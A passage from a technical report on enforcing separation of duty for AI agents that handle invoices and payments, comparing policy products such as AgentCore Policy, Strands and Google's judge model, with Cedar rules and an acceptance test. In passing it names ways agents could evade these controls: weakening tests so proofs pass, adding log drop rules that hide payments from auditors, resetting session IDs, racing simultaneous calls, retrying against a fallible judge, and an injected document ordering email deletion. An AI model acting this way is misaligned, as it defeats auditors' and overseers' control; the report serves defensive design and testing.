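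A coding agent may have write access to the policy repository. The same-party test applies here too, so if one of Alice's agents writes a change and another reviews it, Alice is responsible for both steps. Agents can propose changes, but their accounts should have no access to the live policies, the mapping or the deployment system. The reviewer also has to check changes to the tests and reference policies, because an agent trying to make a failed proof pass could weaken the property being proved instead of fixing the policy.

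Log settings need the same protection. Open Policy Agent's masking and drop rules are written in Rego, like the payment rules, and may be in the same repository. An agent that added a drop rule for allowed payments would keep the entries an auditor needs most out of the log without changing any decision. Under AC-5, the people who manage the audit log should own the masking and drop rules, and the people who write the payment policy should not be able to change them.

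## What current products enforce and how to test them

Instead of building its own gateway, a company can buy one of several products that now check each tool call before it runs. For separation of duty, the buyer also has to find out whether the product can establish who entered INV-7, how long it keeps that record, and whether it compares people or only agents.

### What each product checks

The policy check in AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). It accepts rules written in Cedar and in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions about earlier events (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*).

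Strands Agents offers two checks that run inside the agent's own process. One is the Cedar handler, and the other connects Microsoft's toolkit to Strands and reads its rules from a YAML file (Strands Agents, *Agent Governance Toolkit*). Google's semantic governance policies instead use a second language model to judge each call. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the preview version.

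| | AgentCore Policy | Strands Cedar handler | Microsoft's toolkit in Strands | Google's semantic governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement point | Gateway outside the agent | Agent process | Agent process | Outside the agent, for example at a gateway |
| Language | Cedar or Dogwood | Cedar | YAML | Plain language |
| Facts available | Caller, tool, arguments, earlier events | User, tool, arguments, hour, call count, fields the company adds | User, tool, call count, fields the company adds | Conversation, agent's instructions, policies |
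| History within a session | Calls with arguments and results | Number of successful calls per tool | Number of calls per tool | The conversation |
| History across sessions | Only if the caller reuses a session ID, for up to 24 hours | Company must supply it | Company must supply it | Not documented |
| Conflict on one invoice | Customer can write the rule | Customer must add the facts | Customer must add the facts | Only if the judge can see who did what |
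| Outcomes | Allow or deny | Allow or deny | Allow, deny or steer | Pass or block |
| Waiting for a person's approval | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Decision log | CloudWatch | Not documented | Not documented | Cloud Logging, with the judge's reasons |

"Steer" means the toolkit returns guidance to the agent instead of a plain refusal. The guidance could tell Bob's agent to ask Dana for approval, but the toolkit doesn't collect her answer.

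The toolkit's documented conditions compare a field with a fixed value, such as a call count below 5. To enforce the invoice rule, the company has to compare the payer with the person who entered the invoice in its own code, then give the toolkit the result:

```yaml
policies:
  - name: independent-payment
    effect: allow
    actions: ["release_payment"]
    conditions:
      session.independent_payer:
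        eq: true
```

The toolkit refuses any call that no rule matches, so it should block the payment if the rule is written as an "allow" and the comparison is missing.

The Cedar handler can reload its policies while an agent is running. If the new file is invalid, the handler reports an error and keeps the old policies, according to Strands Agents. That prevents a typo from removing every rule, but it also prevents an urgent restriction from taking effect if it contains a typo. Whoever reloads the policies should check for the error and then test a payment that the new rule forbids.

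Authorization vendors such as Auth0 and AuthZed sell a different part of the system, the relationship engine. It can store the fact that Alice entered INV-7 for as long as the company wants, and deny her permission to pay it in any session. But the company still has to record the relationship after each entry and connect the engine to a gateway.

SAP's and Oracle's controls for ERP systems start from the conflict matrix. The tools described earlier look for conflicting access or search completed transactions, so they may detect a violation by an agent's account only after the payment has gone through. If a vendor advertises separation of duty for agents, the buyer should ask whether the product only reviews permissions or allows and blocks individual calls, and whether it checks if two agents are acting for the same person.

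### The invoice rule in AgentCore

Of the four products in the table, only AgentCore has a documented way for written rules to search earlier calls by their arguments. If enter_invoice and release_payment both take the invoice number as an argument, a company could write the invoice rule like this:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ERP___release_payment",
  resource
) when temporal {
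  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"ERP___enter_invoice"::request{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.invoice_id: context.input.invoice_id
    }
};
```

The rule forbids a payment if the session contains a permitted request from the last 24 hours to enter the same invoice. `::request` matches the earlier call even if the ERP system never replied. The company also needs a rule for the opposite order. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* uses a similar pair of rules to make two actions mutually exclusive.

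The matrix's three conflicts on the same invoice take six such rules, which is within the limit of 25 per policy engine given in AWS's *Temporal policies*. These rules can't cover the supplier conflict, which lasts 90 days, because no condition can look back more than 24 hours and the release_payment call doesn't identify the supplier.

The rule searches only one policy session. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, the application calling the gateway chooses the session ID, and the gateway combines it with the caller's authenticated identity. AWS recommends a new ID for each conversation, but a stable ID for each user if a rule has to cover several conversations. Suppose Alice's agent entered INV-7 at 10:14 on Monday and another policy generally permits her to make payments. The documented behaviour gives these answers:

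| Attempt to pay INV-7 | New ID per conversation | One ID per user |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 11:00, same conversation | Refuse | Refuse |
| Monday 11:00, second agent logged in as Alice, in its own conversation | Allow | Refuse |
| Monday 11:00, second agent with its own identity | Allow | Allow |
| Tuesday 09:12, new conversation | Allow | Refuse |
| Tuesday 10:30, new conversation | Allow | Allow |

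With the recommended setting, the rule works like the session rule, except that it compares invoices. Using one ID per user is much better, but Alice can still pay the invoice if she waits a little more than a day.

The company's application should choose the session ID, and the agent should have no way to change it. AWS warns that a caller who controls the ID can reset a limit by starting a new session. For that reason, AWS says its session-based rate limit is not a security control against a determined caller. Once a call has entered AgentCore, a signed token carries the session ID between AWS's gateway and agent runtime, so the agent can't alter it there. This works only within one AWS account and region. A company whose calls pass through its own Kubernetes cluster between the two has to add code that forwards the token.

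Changing the rules clears the history too. When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS ends the engine's active sessions. The next call in an old session fails, and the caller has to start a new session with an empty history. If this happened at noon on Monday, Alice's agent could pay INV-7 that afternoon, even if the administrator had only added an unrelated rule.

A company can avoid most of these problems by getting the facts from the ERP system. It could build a tool called check_payer that looks up the people who entered and approved the invoice and compares them with the user in the verified credentials. This policy would then permit the payment:

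```cedar
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ERP___release_payment",
  resource
) when temporal {
  formerly within 1m
    AgentCore::Action::"ERP___check_payer"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.invoice_id: context.input.invoice_id,
      output.independent: true
    }
};
```

The rule now works across days and sessions because the ERP system supplies the history each time. If the ERP system returns no answer, the policy engine also refuses the payment, unless a broader policy permits it. However, the invoice could change within that minute, so the payment tool still has to lock it and repeat the comparison, and by then the company has written most of the control itself.

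### Approvals in AgentCore

AWS's example of a single-use approval permits a transfer if an approval completed within the last hour and no transfer has completed since. This stops an agent from making one transfer after another on the same approval. But if the agent sends two transfers together, neither has completed when the engine checks the other, so both could pass. If a transfer goes through but its reply never arrives, the approval could also still appear unused.

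The history can't easily establish that two people took part either. `count` counts events regardless of who caused them, so two approvals by Carol would satisfy a rule that requires two. Because the gateway keeps each caller's session separate, an approval that Dana makes under her own login isn't in Bob's history. The company would have to build an approval tool for Bob's agent to call. The tool would wait for Dana's decision and return it to Bob's session. It would also have to confirm that Dana may approve the payment, and the ERP system would have to confirm that nobody has changed the amount or the bank account since she approved it.

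AWS advises callers to wait for one action's response before sending another that depends on it, but an attacker, or two sub-agents working separately, might not. AgentCore gives each event an exact timestamp for ordering, but AWS doesn't document whether two conflicting calls that arrive together can both pass, so the acceptance test has to check this.

Temporal rules also make decisions harder to replay. A Cedar decision doesn't depend on earlier requests (InfoQ, 2026), but an auditor replaying a Dogwood decision also needs every earlier event in the session that the rule could have matched.

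### Rules that a model judges

Google's judge compares each proposed call with the company's written rules and with the user's request, and the call has to pass both tests. In Pogorelec's example, a finance team's agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to addresses at its own company. The judge allows an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. When the agent reads a planning document with hidden instructions to delete draft emails, the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

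A deterministic engine would handle this example poorly. No field in an email call shows whether the text contains unreleased results, and nobody can list in advance everything a user might ask for. A judge model suits rules like these, which depend on meaning.

The invoice rule instead depends on a record of who entered each invoice. If Alice tells her agent to pay INV-7, the payment matches her request, so the intent test gives no reason to block it. The judge could apply a written rule against paying an invoice that the same person entered, but only if it had the name of the person who entered INV-7. Google recommends putting the facts a policy needs, such as the date of an earnings release, in the agent's instructions. That works for one date, but a list of who entered every invoice would change throughout the day, so the agent's instructions would be a poor place to keep it.

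Google also warns that the judge's verdicts may vary. Suppose the judge wrongly allows a forbidden call with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If the judge wrongly allows 1% of forbidden calls, twenty attempts have an 18% chance of getting at least one through. Errors on repeated attempts are probably related, so the real figure could be higher or lower. A deterministic engine refuses all twenty if the facts and policy stay the same. Wrong refusals also add up. If the judge blocked 1% of harmless calls, about a quarter of 30-call tasks would have at least one needless refusal.

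A company could use the judge as an extra restriction on payments. The policy engine would decide whether Bob may pay the invoice, and the judge could still block the payment if nobody had asked for it. The company would also have to turn off streaming, where the model sends its response piece by piece, because Google's judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses.

### What vendors have announced

AWS announced the Greenlight service in December 2026, also as a preview. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and logs, and automated reasoning looks for conflicts between the rules. Before accepting a rule, the team can see which recorded calls the rule would have blocked. Greenlight then deploys the approved rules to AgentCore's gateway or to an agent sandbox, according to Pogorelec's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

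Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Greenlight also looks for combinations of access that could let an agent do something unintended. This check resembles the permission rule and might warn a company that one agent can both enter and pay invoices. Support for systems of several agents is still planned, so a buyer shouldn't assume that Greenlight would notice that two agents both work for Alice.

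When AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, introduced the service, he said that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% would get through 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*. The figure is closer to 37% if errors at each step are independent. But a policy check prevents only the errors that break a rule.

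There is little evidence from customers so far. Pogorelec names LoanLogics, which sells software for auditing mortgages, and Delta Air Lines among the early users. LoanLogics wants to check its agents against thousands of lending policies and keep an audit trail, and Delta wants to verify that its agents follow airline policies. These are plans, and there are no published figures yet for violations prevented or legitimate work blocked. Until customers publish them, a company's own tests are better evidence than a list of early users.

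### How far products have closed the gap

Surapani and colleagues describe an enforcement gap in the platforms they reviewed up to mid-2026. Cloud platforms could check whether an agent was allowed to call an interface, but not whether that particular call was right for the user's task or safe after the calls before it. They rated Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service that relies on the cloud provider's ordinary permission system. AgentCore Policy does better on some of their requirements:

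| Requirement | Bedrock Agents, as rated | AgentCore Policy, as documented |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a call to a person | Identifies the agent's service role but not the human | Carries the original caller's identity from one step to the next |
| Narrow the permissions when one agent hands work to another | None | Not documented |
| Limit cumulative use | None | Counts calls and adds up amounts within a session |
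| Check each call | By action and resource | Also by arguments and earlier calls in the session |

Some of this predates the review. AgentCore Policy was already on sale in March, so the table partly compares two products from the same company. The third row also overstates the improvement. Surapani and colleagues were mainly concerned that an agent could combine pieces of information that are harmless separately, and a limit on the number or value of transfers doesn't prevent that.

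Google's intent check is a step towards judging whether a call suits the task. Raman (2026) writes in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its software for confining agents, partly because Cedar offers a path to temporal (history-based) policies.

Surapani and colleagues concluded that the strongest arrangement combined several parts rather than using a single product. That is still true for the invoice rule. AgentCore can stop many calls at the gateway, but a company has to rely on the ERP system for conflicts that last longer than a day.

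### An acceptance test

The following eight probes test a product on a copy of the company's system. Before starting, the tester should confirm that the product is blocking calls and not just logging them. AgentCore has a log-only mode and Google has a dry-run mode, and in either one the log can show refusals for payments that actually went through. The tester should therefore count payments in the test ERP system.

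Bob's agent should first pay a small invoice that Alice entered and Carol approved. If that payment fails, the refusals below prove little. Probes 1 to 4, 7 and 8 use new 1,000-dollar invoices, which don't need Dana's approval. With a 48,000-dollar invoice, the approval rule could block Alice's payment and hide a failure of the invoice rule. Unless the probe gives other details, Alice's agent enters each invoice and Carol approves it.

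| Probe | Expected result | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same session: Alice's agent tries to pay the invoice it has just entered | Refused under the invoice rule | The rule isn't active, or the tools map to the wrong duties |
| 2. New session: Alice's agent tries again 25 hours later | Refused | The history ends with the session or after a day |
| 3. Second agent: another of Alice's agents, with its own credentials, tries to pay | Refused | The product compares agents instead of people |
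| 4. Simultaneous calls: Bob has entered the invoice; one of Alice's agents corrects it while another pays it | Exactly one call succeeds, in every repetition | Checking the history and adding to it are separate steps |
| 5. Altered approval: Dana approves Bob's payment of 48,000 dollars, then somebody changes the supplier's bank account | No payment until Dana approves again | The approval covers the invoice number but not the payment details |
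| 6. Reused approval: Bob's agent makes an approved payment, then requests it again under a new operation key | One payment | The approval stays valid after use |
| 7. Missing fact: the tester removes the record of who entered the invoice, and Bob's agent tries to pay | Refused, with an error that identifies the missing record | A prohibition stops working when its data is missing |
| 8. Engine offline: the tester stops the policy engine, and Bob's agent tries to pay | Refused as "check unavailable"; succeeds after a restart | The gateway lets calls through when it has no decision |

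Probe 1 should be paired with a second test in the same session, in which Alice's agent tries to pay an invoice that Bob entered and Carol approved. If the product refuses that payment, it is enforcing the session rule and will block legitimate work.

For probe 6, the test ERP system should accept duplicate payments. Otherwise its duplicate check may block the second payment and hide the fact that the approval can be reused. The tester should also send two payments at the same time under one approval, since AWS's single-use example could fail in that case.

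Some results are predictable from the documentation. The AgentCore column below assumes the temporal rule shown earlier, one session ID per user and no check_payer tool. The Strands column assumes a Cedar policy that requires the names of the payer and the person who entered the invoice, both from trusted sources, and forbids the payment if the names match.

| Probe | AgentCore | Strands Cedar handler |
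|---|---|---|
| 1. Same session | Pass | Pass |
| 2. New session | Fail | Pass |
| 3. Second agent | Fail, because the agent has its own identity | Pass, if the application supplies Alice's name |
| 4. Simultaneous calls | Not documented | Fail, unless the payment tool locks and rechecks the invoice |
| 5. Altered approval | Depends on the company's approval tool | Depends on the company's code |
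| 6. Reused approval | Pass in sequence; may fail if sent together | Depends on the company's code |
| 7. Missing fact | Fail | Pass |
| 8. Engine offline | Not documented | Pass for an engine error |

The Strands handler does better on probes 2 and 7 because the company has connected it to the ERP system, not because its built-in history is better. AgentCore would give similar results on those probes with the check_payer tool.

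A judge model needs many more repetitions. If it refuses a forbidden payment 300 times out of 300, the tester can be about 95% confident that it wrongly allows fewer than 1% of such calls, provided the runs are independent. The tester should also vary the wording of the request, because requests from people and injected documents won't all be worded the same way.

The company should run the probes once with only the new product enforcing the rules and again with the ERP system's own checks turned on. A product that fails probe 2 may still be useful if the database reliably refuses the payment. If both layers fail the same probe, the agent shouldn't have access to release_payment until somebody has fixed at least one of them.
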